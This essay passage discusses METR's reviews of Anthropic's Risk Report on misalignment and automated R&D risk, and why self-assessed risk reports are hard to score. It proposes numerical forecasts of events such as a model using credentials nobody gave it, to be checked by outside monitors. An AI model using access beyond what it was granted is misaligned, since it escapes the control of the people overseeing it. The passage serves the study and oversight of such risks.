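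Two people can both estimate that a risk is low for quite different reasons. Outside review can examine those reasons, which a score can't do. In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That reason will stop applying as models improve. Their review described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

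Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions during that process.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic more openly about automated research. Its review of the February edition, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the report didn't adequately support its rating of "very low". METR had much more access to internal data for the August edition. It agreed in its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, while Anthropic had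 judged that they hadn't.

That disagreement matters because crossing the threshold triggers additional safeguards, so the developer's own assessment affects what it has to do next. This is the approval problem without an accuracy score, which means that β is zero in Lovén and Tarkoma's model and no bar can separate safe developers from unsafe ones by their reports alone. Reputation and legal liability presumably penalize understatement to some degree, and Anthropic did raise its own misalignment rating, but nobody knows how large the penalty is.

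A developer could make part of its next report scorable by adding numerical forecasts of smaller events. It might state the probability that, within six months, a model uses credentials that nobody gave it on an internal system, or that a named reviewer with full access concludes that a threshold has been crossed. With twenty such forecasts at about 5% each, the expected number of events would be one per report, which is enough to build up a record over several years. Someone other than the developer should look for the events, because a company that had forecast few incidents would get a better score by monitoring its models less closely.
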